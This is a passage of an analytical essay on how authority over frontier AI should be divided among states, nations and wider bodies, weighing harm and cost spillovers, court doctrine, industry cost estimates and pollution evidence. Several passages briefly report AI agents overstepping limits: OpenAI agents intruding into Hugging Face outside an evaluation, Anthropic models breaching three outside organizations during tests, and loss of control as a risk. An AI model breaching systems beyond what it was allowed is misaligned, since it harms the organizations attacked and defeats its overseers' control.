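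The evidence about likelihood is weaker for the last rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes its most confident claims about cyberattacks. It finds that criminals and government-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but leaves open whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Such attacks can cross borders. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations around the world and had broken into a few of them.

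The 2017 NotPetya attack did not involve AI, but it shows how far the damage from a cyberattack can reach in the worst case. The malicious program spread from Ukraine and disabled systems at companies including Maersk in Denmark and Merck in the United States. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

Bengio and his colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that a novice could succeed. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, and according to the review, it is hard to say how much these requirements still hold people back. The possible reach of the harm is much less uncertain, since COVID-19 showed that a pathogen can spread worldwide.

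Loss of control is the most disputed harm. The review uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the review, published in February 2026, existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, and experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents can cause harm outside an evaluation, but it does not meet the review's definition because OpenAI was able to move to contain the agents once it discovered what they had done.

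These doubts matter a great deal for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but less for deciding which level of government should be responsible, because that depends mainly on who would be injured if the event happened. For example, someone who thinks an AI-assisted pandemic is very unlikely can still agree that no county could contain one.

### The usual case and the worst case

The table has separate columns for the usual and worst cases because a record of past incidents can be misleading. Suppose AI tools cause 100 small incidents a year in one state, each injuring ten residents, and there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that injures ten million people, nearly all of them in other states. The small incidents injure 1,000 people a year. The disaster has never happened, but it adds an expected 10,000 injuries a year. It therefore accounts for about 91 percent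 of expected injuries, yet an official who consulted only the record would conclude that the problem was local.

The result depends heavily on the probability of the disaster. At one in 10,000, the two sources of injury are equal, but at one in 100,000, the disaster accounts for about 9 percent of the total. Estimates for the severe AI risks vary so much that a calculation like this can't settle whether "AI harm" is mostly local or mostly global.

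Separating the functions makes most of that argument unnecessary. The state can investigate the small incidents, since its own residents suffer them, while a wider authority works on preventing the disaster. Both can start before everyone agrees on how likely the disaster is. People still have to agree on how much to spend on preventing it, and those who think it nearly impossible will want to spend very little.

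Analysts can also give the worst case too much weight, because with enough imagination someone can invent a global catastrophe for almost any product, including a tutoring program. A worst case should therefore come with a plausible account of how the harm would travel from the first failure to people far away, and with some evidence for each stage. Infectious disease clearly meets the second half of this requirement, and developers' own tests give at least some support for the first. Nobody has offered a similar account for the tutoring program. This standard will leave some harms with local governments until better evidence arrives, which is a risk if the first evidence is the disaster itself.

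### Where the developer is and where the injured people are

California has unusual power over frontier AI because many developers are located there, and its officials can question their employees and inspect their offices. Bommasani and colleagues call the state the center of AI innovation and argue that its concentration of companies gives it both the ability and the responsibility to help keep the technology safe. But most of the people at risk live elsewhere, since Californians are only about 12 percent of Americans and half a percent of the world's population.

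The Hugging Face intrusion crossed a state border in this way. OpenAI is in San Francisco, while Hugging Face is based in New York and has users in many countries. A California law might have prevented the intrusion, and New York could have helped Hugging Face recover, but neither state contained both the cause and everyone it could harm. Also in July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests. Anthropic is in San Francisco too, but those organizations and their customers may be elsewhere.

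The separation is clearer in international cases. If an agent from an American developer got into Australia's Medicare portal, which people use to claim public health benefits, the Australian government could secure the portal and help the patients. It could not enter the developer's offices in California. The United States could, but the patients have no vote there.

The location of the computers can mislead in the same way. A model may train in Texas, run on servers in Ireland and injure someone in Brazil. Texas has a strong claim to decide about the training cluster's power supply, and Ireland has one for the servers' power, but the injury happens outside both. The developer's location still matters, because some functions, such as audits, depend on access to the company. But the government that can carry out a task may not be the one whose people need it done, so it should be clear who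 needs the task done before anyone bargains over who can do it.

### Disapproval as a spillover

How far a harm reaches also depends on what counts as an injury. Suppose state A lets employers fire workers on a program's decision alone. People in state B find this degrading, although none of them works in A or has family there. If their distress counts as a spillover, then A's choice has effects outside its borders, and the economic rule would move the decision to the national government.

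Butler and Macey, who devised the matching principle, objected to counting psychological effects of this kind. Nearly every local decision upsets someone elsewhere, so counting them would assign all work to the highest level of government and defeat the principle's purpose of dividing work between governments.

Counting outsiders' disapproval of a practice also requires counting their disapproval of ending it. Suppose two million people outside A would each pay $5 a year to end its practice, and 1.5 million others, who dislike regulation, would each pay $8 to protect it. Ending the practice is then worth $10 million a year to the first group, and keeping it is worth $12 million to the second, so A should apparently keep it for the sake of people who will never work there. A small change in either amount would reverse the answer, and neither group has to prove that it would pay what it says.

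People do sometimes value distant things, and economists take those values seriously in other fields. Smith and colleagues made this argument about people who care about a river they do not live near. The best-known estimate comes from the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Carson and colleagues (1992) surveyed American households for the state of Alaska and estimated that the public would have paid about $2.8 billion to prevent another such spill, although most of those surveyed would never see that coast. A government that counted only the losses of local fishermen and tourists would have left out this value.

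Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, argued that answers to such surveys do not measure people's real preferences, partly because people often offer about the same amount to protect a small part of something as to protect much more of it. The problem would probably be worse for AI, since many people have strong feelings about the technology and little experience of what a particular rule would change.

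A workable compromise is to ask whether a distant person would be worse off even if she never heard about the event. This test would count a higher power bill caused by a data center two states away, or a deepfake of a woman that strangers share without her knowledge. It would exclude the disapproval that a person in state B feels toward A's firing rule. It would also exclude the value that people place on a distant coast, so it would not satisfy Smith and colleagues. But it keeps the physical, financial and reputational injuries that most AI oversight depends on, and officials can look for evidence of them without asking people how upset they are.

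Some practices deserve a national ban even though they fail the test. Most people think a worker's protection from racial discrimination should not depend on which state she lives in, and would think so even if discrimination in one state had no effect on any other. The argument is that every citizen has a right to that protection. Supporters of a national ban on AI-only firing can argue the same way, but they then have to defend the right itself, which they cannot do by showing where people are offended by the practice.

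## Step two: trace who bears the cost of a rule

Rules, like harms, can affect people in other jurisdictions. Suppose a state orders a developer to spend three more months testing a model before releasing it. If the developer makes only one version, customers in the other 49 states and abroad also wait three months. Some of them may welcome the extra testing, but none had a vote on it. A cost spillover is the part of a rule's cost that falls on people outside the jurisdiction that made the rule.

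Officials tend to regulate too little when they overlook harms to outsiders and too much when they overlook the costs their rules impose on outsiders. Most state rules for frontier AI involve both kinds of spillover, so considering only one can't show whether a rule will be too weak or too strict.

### Frazier's argument

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, bases a constitutional argument on cost spillovers. He presented it to a House subcommittee in his *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) and published it as an essay, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. It starts from three principles he finds in the founding of the United States. First, the federal government alone handles matters essential to the country's economic and political stability, and a state gains no extra power because Congress has failed to act. Second, a state's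 authority ends at its border, however large the state is. Virginia had about 20 percent of the population at the founding but no more right to direct national affairs than Delaware. Third, government needs the consent of the governed, and people in Ohio have no say over who sits in California's legislature.

Applying these principles to AI depends on how developers make models. A training run can last several months and uses an enormous amount of computing. Frazier argues that no lab can afford one for each of the 50 states, and that even a second model, made for one state's preferences, would be "a billion dollar undertaking". A lab that changes its training to satisfy California therefore changes the model that everyone else gets. If the change delays the model, people in other states wait longer for better medicine or schooling. Frazier concludes that the federal government should regulate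 the development of frontier models and the states should regulate their use. As discussed in step one, this division is hard to apply to open-weight models and agents.

The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* is more cautious about the law than about the technology. It concedes that scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution limits a state's power beyond its borders, and that the line is hard to draw in a digital economy, where nearly every state law has some effect elsewhere.

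### Why pork was different

The main obstacle to Frazier's argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against two farm groups that had challenged California's Proposition 12. The measure, which voters approved in 2018, forbids the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the farmers affected lived in other states. The farm groups estimated that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2 percent at the farm, and that out-of-state firms would initially bear most of the cost.

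The farm groups relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, which lets courts strike down some state laws that burden trade between states even if Congress has not legislated on the subject. They asked for an almost automatic ban on state laws that control commerce outside the state. The Supreme Court refused, partly because virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders.

They also invoked an older balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Four justices found no substantial burden. Chief Justice Roberts and four others, including Justice Barrett, found one, but Barrett still voted to uphold the law because she thought a court could not weigh its costs against its moral and health benefits.

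A state AI law could still fail in court. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) count six justices who want to keep the balancing test. They also cite a 2025 appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales made outside the state.

Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. They emphasize that the pork producers could change all their farms, set some aside for California, or stop selling there. Frazier argues that AI developers lack the second choice. A farmer can build new pens for some pigs and sell the rest elsewhere, but a lab cannot set aside part of a training run.

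Later evidence shows that Californians were paying much of the cost of their own rule. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared shop prices in California with those in states without such a rule. In the two years after full enforcement began in January 2024, the gap was 72.7 cents a pound wider than before. The relative price of sausage, which the rule exempts, did not change. Pork that met the standard averaged only 5.3 percent of wholesale volume, so most of the industry had carried on as before.

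The comparison would miss a price rise that reached every state, and it does not measure farmers' losses. But it supports the factual part of Frazier's distinction, because a separate supply chain kept much of the cost inside the state that wanted the rule. If developers cannot separate their products in the same way, more of the cost will fall outside the state.

### The obstruction doctrine

Frazier has since looked for a legal rule that would survive the pork decision. His July 2026 Cato Institute paper, *The Obstruction Doctrine*, groups a century of cases under that name. Under the doctrine, courts would strike down three kinds of state law, and he finds all three in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus line from Seattle to Portland because its officials thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court held that the refusal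 suppressed competition and did nothing for road safety.

The first prong covers laws that cut off access to a national market. Frazier's example is a Mississippi rule that kept out Louisiana milk because the two states had no reciprocal agreement, although inspectors had found nothing wrong with the milk.

The second prong covers laws on subjects that need one national rule. Arizona once limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70, so railroads had to break up longer trains before they entered the state and reassemble them afterward. The Court struck down the limits even though Congress had declined to set its own. The case is the closest precedent for a rule on AI training because Arizona's law let the strictest state decide how companies operated elsewhere.

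The third prong protects long-running federal projects. In a case about Iowa's limit on truck length, the Court inferred a federal interest in open highways without citing a specific statute.

Frazier applies the first prong to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the second to New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers. He does not claim that courts have adopted the doctrine. In a shorter article of the same name, Frazier (2026) writes that no single source endorses it and that a handful of cases cannot justify remaking the law. Some of those cases are also weak guides to AI because they don't show what would happen to a rule with real safety benefits. The Court found Iowa's safety benefit illusory, and in a similar case Wisconsin offered no sound evidence for its limit.

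The larger problem for externality matching is that the doctrine covers the costs a state's laws impose on other states, but not the harms that spread when a state fails to regulate. Frazier accepts that if a court strikes down a state law and Congress does not or cannot act, there will be no rule. People in other states would then escape the cost of the state's rule but remain exposed to the danger it addressed. Justice Brennan's opinion in the Iowa case objects to a state making its own roads safer by moving hazards onto its neighbors' roads. A state that shelters a careless developer does something similar, but it may do so without passing a law that a court could strike down.

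### The model, the release or the paperwork

Frazier's argument is strongest when a rule reaches the training run, and many rules do not.

| What the rule changes | Example | How far one state's rule reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A ban on some kinds of training data | Everywhere, unless the developer pays for a second model |
| The release | No release until the model passes a test | Everywhere for open weights; otherwise the developer can hold the model back in one state |
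| The product | An age check or a notice to users | Mostly inside the state, if the developer can tell where users are |
| The paperwork | A published safety plan or an incident report | The developer's staff costs, which customers and shareholders elsewhere may share |

Even a rule about the model may not require developers to train a second one from scratch, since fine-tuning can cheaply change a finished model's behavior. If a state wanted its residents' chatbot to refuse more requests, the developer could probably comply with a fine-tuned version or a filter. A limit on what the model learns during its initial training would be much harder to confine to one state.

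Publication and reporting duties do not require a second training run. Frazier writes in a Cato Institute paper that the RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety protocols, answer to a new state office and report serious incidents within 72 hours. He argues that a developer cannot train models that satisfy New York, California and other states at the same time. But none of the duties he lists governs how a developer trains a model, and a company can send the same incident report to two states.

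Perault and Ramaswamy make nearly the opposite complaint about the version of the act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. They argue that it did nothing to strengthen protection against harmful uses of AI and only required costly procedures. If that is right, Frazier's objection about training mostly doesn't apply. But they add that the same version could have kept a developer in Washington State from publishing an open-weight model if it created an unreasonable risk. That would have been a rule about release, with effects on people everywhere.

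Training a separate model for each state can cost far more than preparing separate paperwork. Suppose a safety plan costs $5 million to prepare and $200,000 to adapt for each additional state. Fifty versions would cost $14.8 million. Fifty training runs at $1 billion each would cost $50 billion, more than 3,000 times as much.

Paperwork requirements can still do harm. Perault and Ramaswamy worry that startups, often without a general counsel, would have to write safety protocols and arrange audits, though this concern applies less to rules that cover only the largest developers. Having to file several reports within 72 hours would also take time from the people trying to contain an incident. A company that has to publish its test results may train its next model differently to avoid embarrassment, so a disclosure rule can indirectly affect the model.

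But publication also benefits outsiders. Once a developer publishes a safety plan for California, people in Ohio can read it for free. An estimate of the spillover is misleading if it includes Ohio's share of the cost but not the information Ohio receives.

### The industry's cost estimates

Trade groups have published much larger numbers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates how much the federal government would save through 2035 if Congress displaced state AI laws.

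About $39 billion of Wagener's total comes from cheaper federal contractors. He assumed that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise its adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent saving, which he applied to $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services. The other $561 billion is tax revenue. He used a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise national output by 1.5 percent by 2035. The extra output adds up to about $3.2 trillion over ten years, and he assumed the government would collect 17.3 percent of it.

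The tax calculation counts everything AI is expected to add to the economy as a gain from preemption, which would be correct only if AI added nothing while state laws remained in force. Wagener claims only that adoption would probably slow significantly. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the tax figure would fall from $561 billion to about $56 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

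Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax revenue. It used a more optimistic growth forecast than the later version but counted the extra output as a flat $120 billion a year instead of letting it build up over time. The total more than doubled because of choices like this, not because anyone had measured the effect of a state law.

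Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, used a study of Colorado's SB 205, a law on discrimination by AI systems, to estimate the effect of applying its requirements nationwide. If small businesses' investment in AI slowed by 0.17 percent, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If productivity fell by 1 percent, as the Colorado study projected for that state, the country could lose 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of output by 2030. The difference between the two job estimates comes almost entirely from which effect one assumes.

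These numbers are the estimated cost of one law applied everywhere, though Crenshaw and Richards present them as the cost of a patchwork of state laws. A federal law with the same content could cost just as much, so the estimate is more useful for deciding how strict a rule should be than for deciding which level of government should write it.

The study behind the Chamber's estimate projected a loss of $7 billion for Colorado. That is 13 percent of the Chamber's national figure, although Colorado has less than 2 percent of the country's people. Part of the gap could come from business moving to other states, which would be a loss for Colorado but not for the nation.

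ACT (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure may be informative about a small company's hiring tool, but applied to a $1 billion training run, it would mean about $172 million of compliance work. That is hard to believe for a safety plan and some incident reports, because the work does not grow in proportion to the computing.

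All these estimates cover AI laws or systems well beyond frontier AI, and none separates the cost to residents of the state that makes the rule from the cost to everyone else. Even an accurate national total would not show that split.

### Both spillovers in one formula

Let s be the strictness of a rule on a scale from 0 to 100. One more step prevents harm worth a total of 100 − s worldwide, so the early steps help most. The same step costs the world a total of s, so each step costs more than the one before. The best level for the world is 50, where the harm prevented by one more step equals its cost.

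Now take a government whose own people receive a share b of the benefits and bear a share c of the costs. If it counts nobody else, it will tighten the rule until b(100 − s) = cs. Solving for s gives

s = 100b/(b + c).

The shares in the table are assumptions. The benefit shares roughly follow each place's share of the world's population, with California as the host state, the United States as the host country and a state of 20 million people in the last row. The cost shares are guesses based on the assumption that a large part of the cost falls on the developer's employees, its investors and the governments that tax it, many of them in the host state, where the developer has its main operations.

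| Who decides | Share of benefits (b) | Share of costs (c) | Strictness chosen | Part of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100% | 100% | 50 | none |
| Host state | 0.5% | 30% | about 2 | 94% |
| Host country | 4% | 60% | about 6 | 77% |
| State without developers | 0.25% | 0.1% | about 71 | 18% |

The last column compares each result with the best one, a rule at 50, which produces a net gain of 2,500. A rule d steps above or below 50 produces d² less. With these shares, the host state's rule is much too weak and the other state's rule is too strict.

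Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by b gives s = 100/(1 + c/b), so only the ratio of the two shares matters. A state with 0.25 percent of both the benefits and the costs would choose 50, the same level that the whole world would choose. Outsiders would bear 99.75 percent of the rule's cost, but they would also receive 99.75 percent of its protection. A large cost spillover therefore does not by itself show that a state's rule is too strict. Frazier would also have to show that outsiders' share of the costs is larger than their share of the benefits. His objection about consent would remain, since outsiders would still have no vote.

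Moving the decision to a larger government may not help much either. The host country has eight times the host state's share of the benefits but also twice its share of the costs, so the rule rises only from 2 to 6.

The balancing test from *Pike* fits this situation poorly because it weighs a law's burden against its local benefits. If the host state somehow adopted the ideal rule, at 50, the total benefit would be 3,750 and the total cost 1,250. Only 0.5 percent of the benefit, or about 19, would be local, while 70 percent of the cost, or 875, would fall outside the state. A court that read the test literally could strike down the rule even though its total benefit is three times its total cost.

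Courts have an older reason to trust state safety laws, and it fits the formula better. Justice O'Connor, in a passage quoted in Frazier's Cato Institute paper, observed that the burden of such laws usually falls on local businesses, so the state's own politics will restrain the state. In the formula, c is usually large enough to keep a state from going too far. That restraint weakens when the regulated companies are all outside the state.

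### Finding the real shares

The 0.1 percent in the last row is the least certain number in the table. If the host country bears 60 percent of the cost, including 30 percent in the host state, the other 49 states share the remaining 30 percent. If that share were spread by population, a state of 20 million would bear about 2 percent and would choose about 11, which is too weak, instead of 71. The state would choose an overly strict rule only if nearly all of the remaining American cost fell in a few other states, such as those with large AI offices or many of the developers' investors.

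The shares also depend on the rule. If a rule mainly delays a model, the burden falls on users, who live almost everywhere and have to wait for it. If it makes a developer hire auditors, the developer pays first. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that developers often cannot pass such costs on because many people use AI products for free. Investors and employees would then bear the cost, or users would get a worse free product.

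Payroll records, state tax receipts, shareholders' home addresses and the number of users in each state would help replace the assumed cost shares. Evidence of how much developers raise prices or delay products when a rule takes effect would also help. The pork study compared a place that has the rule with places that do not, before and after enforcement, and used a product exempt from the rule as a check. The same method would work for an age-verification rule that applies in one state, but not for a rule that changes the model everywhere, because every place would be affected.

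The benefit shares are harder to estimate. For fraud or chatbot injuries, incident reports could show where victims live. For a pandemic, population is only a starting point, because some countries have better hospitals and a rule might protect some groups more than others. The formula also assumes that the value of extra strictness falls steadily, which may not be true when the harm is vast.

### What the formula omits

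A state may be unable to impose a strict rule it wants if developers can leave. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in a small state whose rule would cost it $300 million a year. The developer would do better to leave. The option to leave protects the rest of the country from some costly rules made by small states, but not from those made by large ones. Another Cato Institute paper calls the influence of California's market on other states the "Sacramento Effect". Developers of open-weight models have less freedom to leave, since they cannot control where people use copies of their models.

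Several governments may also act at once. If one state chooses 2 and another chooses 71, a developer that wants to sell a single model in both states has to meet the stricter rule, so the host state's leniency has no effect.

The formula treats every dollar of cost and benefit as politically equal, but a few developers can organize more easily than millions of people who each face a small risk, which would push a host state's rule even lower. Concern for reputation could push it up, because if a disaster caused by one developer ruined the host state's whole AI industry, the state would suffer far more than its 0.5 percent of the population suggests. If the state received 10 percent of the benefits of prevention and bore 30 percent of the costs, it would choose 25.

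People also care about outsiders. If residents of the host state value every benefit and cost to outsiders at a tenth of their own, the state's share of the benefits rises to about 10 percent and its share of the costs to 37 percent, so it chooses about 22 instead of 2. Modest concern for outsiders may help explain why California regulates frontier developers at all.

That concern has to include the costs to outsiders. The state without developers would choose almost exactly 50 if its residents valued outsiders' benefits and costs at a tenth of their own. If they valued outsiders' safety at a tenth of their own but ignored outsiders' costs, they would choose 99. The sponsor of the RAISE Act said the act would protect people in "the city, state, country, and world". The Regulatory Review essay treats this remark as an admission that New York was reaching beyond its borders. The remark is also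 evidence that some legislators count benefits to outsiders, though it does not show whether they count the costs.

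## Step three: check whether the higher level would do better

A government has a reason to prevent harm that stays within its borders, since its own voters would suffer, but it may lack the will or ability to do so. The US federal government, for example, has authority over both the source and the destination of nearly all the air pollution that crosses state lines, and Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act in 1970. Yet Revesz (1996), in *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*, argues that the act failed to make states take account of the pollution they sent to their neighbors.

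The act's central rules limit how much pollution the air in each area may contain. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997), Richard Revesz, an American law professor, points out that a state can meet such a limit by exporting its pollution, for example through tall smokestacks near the border. Other parts of the act dealt directly with pollution from upwind states, but in 1996 he reported that downwind states had never managed to restrain their neighbors. *Downwind and out* (2021) finds that companies chose sites for coal plants strategically, and that the act apparently did not stop them. Most of the plants' emissions leave the state within six hours.

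The Environmental Protection Agency later wrote stronger rules on cross-border smog. The Supreme Court upheld one in 2014 and suspended another in 2024 while opponents challenged it. The federal government governed both the polluting states and the states downwind for decades before it did much about the smog. Step three is to compare the lower governments with the higher one as it actually works, including its politics and staff.

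### When a central legislature decides

Oates's case for local choice assumed that a central government would provide the same level of public goods everywhere. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, let the central government treat places differently, but have a legislature of locally elected representatives make the decision. They argue that sharing the cost of local spending creates a conflict between the districts.

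Suppose two identical states inspect the AI tools in their hospitals. In either state, the next hour of inspection is worth $1,200 divided by the number of hours already provided, and it costs $30. The best amount is 40 hours in each state, since 1,200/40 = 30. As before, a share k of the benefit goes to the other state's patients. A state that decides alone ignores that share and chooses 40(1 − k) hours.

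*Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Simpson, 2020) describes how the model works when the representatives don't cooperate. Each state elects one representative, and one of them is picked at random to take control. The random pick represents uncertainty about who will end up in a winning majority. That representative sets the hours in both states, and a national tax splits the cost equally.

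An hour now costs the winner's state only $15, so the winner orders 80(1 − k) hours at home. Only a share k of the benefit from inspections in the other state reaches the winner's voters, so the winner orders 80k hours there. The table compares both arrangements with the best result, 40 hours in each state.

| Share of benefits that crosses the border (k) | Hours in each state under local choice | Hours in the winning and losing states | Loss under local choice | Loss under the legislature |
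|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 72 and 8 | $13 | $1,226 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 60 and 20 | $90 | $345 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 48 and 32 | $266 | $49 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 and 40 | $464 | $0 |

The legislature does worse than local choice until about 32 percent of the benefit crosses the border. A center that had to order the same hours in both states would have chosen 40 and done better than local choice at any positive spillover. The ability to vary rules by place, which looked like an advantage for the center, lets the winning state favor itself. Simpson shows that when the states have different preferences, a center that can vary its rules again needs a larger spillover to outperform local choice than one that must set a uniform rule.

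If the representatives cooperate to maximize their combined benefit, the lottery disappears, but voters have a reason to elect someone who wants more inspection than they do, because the other state will pay half the bill. With no spillover, each state would elect a representative who values inspection twice as much as the median voter does, and both states would get 80 hours, twice the best level. The incentive weakens as spillovers grow, because such a representative also brings more inspections to the neighbor. In this example, a cooperative legislature does better than local choice once k exceeds about 0.24.

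Testing a shared frontier model resembles the case in the last row of the table. The same test protects both states wherever the laboratory is, so a majority can't keep the protection for itself. Congress is therefore better suited to deciding how much testing a model needs than to dividing grants for hospital inspectors among the states. Members would probably still fight over which state got the laboratory.

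The model also splits the cost evenly, but much of the cost of a frontier rule falls on the developers' home state. If a majority in Congress needed California's votes, it might have to accept a rule closer to what California would choose alone.

### Evidence from rivers and air

Pollution researchers have measured what happens when governments can pass a harm on to their neighbors. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal government can authorize a state to issue and enforce pollution permits. States took over this work at different times, so the economist Hilary Sigman could compare water quality at the same monitoring stations under federal and state control. Permanent differences between locations therefore could not explain her results. According to *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017), she found in 2005 that water quality was 4 percent worse downstream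 of authorized states, at a cost of about $17 million a year.

That is a fairly small sum for a country the size of the United States, perhaps because federal standards still applied. The closest AI case would be a national frontier law that the host state enforces. Sigman's result suggests that people in other states could get somewhat weaker protection than the law requires, even if its text stayed the same.

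Lipscomb and Mobarak studied Brazil, where the number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as existing ones split. When a new border appears, people just downstream of it stop being constituents of the officials upstream. The researchers combined maps of the changing borders with 5,989 quarterly measurements of biochemical oxygen demand, a standard sign of sewage in water, from 372 pairs of monitoring stations.

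River pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 percent with each kilometer closer to the border where the river left a county. Each additional border between two stations raised it by about 3 percent. A typical county split, which added one border and moved the nearest exit border from six kilometers away to three, raised pollution by about 9 percent in total.

Growing places might be more likely both to split and to pollute, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the splits dated earlier than they happened. They found no significant border effects in those earlier years. They also compared only places that had split, using differences in how far the borders had moved. In that comparison, the effect of each additional border was about 5 percent, but the rise toward the exit border was no longer statistically significant. Soil erosion, which county officials can't easily steer toward a border, showed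 no clear pattern.

Satellite images show that lights at night grew slightly faster along the last stretch of river before it leaves a county, which fits local experts' explanation that counties let settlements without proper sewers develop there.

Some river basins had committees in which upstream and downstream counties could bargain. Pollution rose by 2.1 percent per kilometer toward the exit border in basins without a committee, compared with 0.3 percent, which was indistinguishable from zero, in basins with one. But the committee sample had only 339 measurements, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

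The Brazilian percentages do not carry over to AI. Sewage does less harm the farther it travels, so a county can protect its own residents by moving it toward the downstream border. A state can't do the same with the dangers of an AI model, because a model on the internet is equally available everywhere. But a state could still favor its own residents in how it enforces its rules. It might strictly enforce rules on chatbots and minors, since local parents would complain otherwise, and put little effort into enforcing a rule against a danger that mostly threatens people elsewhere.

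The small number of developers also makes such effects harder to measure. Lipscomb and Mobarak could average over hundreds of places and many sources of sewage. Because the few AI developers are concentrated in California, one governor's decision could affect most of the industry, and researchers would have nothing similar to compare it with.

*Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2012) compares the losses from ignoring neighbors with the losses from ignoring local differences. It simulates two policies for US air pollution. In one, each state sets the pollution price that is best for its own residents, and in the other, the federal government sets a single national price. According to the working-paper version, *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, the state policies lose about 31.5 percent of the benefits of an ideal policy, while the national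 price loses only 0.2 percent.

A VoxEU column about the study puts the net benefits at $40.9 billion under the state policies and $59.6 billion under the uniform price of $3,912 per ton of sulfur dioxide. The ideal price varies widely, from $1,091 in Maine to $6,199 in California, but ignoring those differences costs very little compared with ignoring the harm to neighboring states.

However, the simulation assumes that states are selfish but that the federal government picks the best possible uniform price. Actual permit prices had recently ranged from $100 to $1,600, according to the same column, far below $3,912. The 0.2 percent figure therefore estimates the loss under an ideal federal government, and the real one was probably doing considerably worse.

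The result also depends on how quickly the cost of cutting pollution rises as more is cut. Engineers can estimate this for power plants, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much risk another $10 million of safety work on a frontier model would remove. Without one, a figure like 31.5 percent for AI would be a guess. The study's general lesson still applies where a danger spreads evenly over the country, because a very large share of the harm then falls on outsiders and the differences between states are small.

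### Whether states race to the bottom

States might also weaken their rules to attract companies and jobs, which economists and lawyers call a race to the bottom. This differs from a spillover because it can happen even when the harm stays inside each state. A spillover, such as pollution blowing across a border, can also occur without a race, since it doesn't depend on companies being able to move.

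Revesz argues that competition between states doesn't generally make their rules too weak. He compares a state to a company that sells the right to locate there, with taxes and regulations as the price. Most people think competition between sellers of ordinary goods is healthy, so anyone who thinks competition between states is harmful should explain the difference.

His main support is a model that Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, many states compete for investment that can move freely, while workers stay where they are. More investment raises local wages but brings pollution. Each state does best by taxing investment only enough to cover the public services that the investment uses, and by tightening its pollution rule until the wages lost from tightening it slightly more would equal what residents would pay for the cleaner air. Nobody outside the state is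 affected, so this is also the best result for the country.

Changing the assumptions can make the rules too weak. For example, a state that depends on taxing companies may accept extra pollution for the revenue. But Revesz shows that other changes make the rules too strict, so he sees no general case for national minimum standards. He adds that if states were racing to weaken their rules, a national pollution standard wouldn't end the race. States would compete by relaxing worker safety rules instead, and if Congress regulated those too, they would move on to consumer protection or taxes.

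Daniel Esty replied in *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* that real states don't much resemble the small, well-informed competitors in such models. They may respond strategically to one another, and they often know too little about a pollutant to put a value on the damage it does. In *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, Kirsten Engel (1997) drew on surveys in which many state officials said that worry about losing industry had affected their decisions, although research on where companies build plants had mostly found that environmental rules mattered little. A state may therefore weaken a rule because of a threat that no company would carry out. This is hard to reconcile with the studies Oates cited, which found no decline in state pollution control in the 1980s, though weaker rules may not quickly affect spending or air quality.

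For frontier AI, the dispute matters less than it first appears. Oates and Schwab assume no spillovers, and Revesz himself calls the spillover argument for federal regulation "analytically unimpeachable". Suppose a California rule would prevent $1 billion of harm nationwide, including $120 million in California, but would drive out a developer that brings the state $500 million. California does better without the rule because it would lose more from the developer's departure than it would gain in protection. But if the developer moved to Texas, most of the $500 million would reappear there, so without the rule the country would give up $1 billion of protection to avoid a much smaller loss.

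Revesz's warning that states would shift to competing through other policies is also weaker here. Many states already offer tax breaks for data centers. If a national testing rule led them to offer larger ones, their own taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That could be worth accepting to remove pressure on a rule that protects everyone.

### Whether a developer could leave

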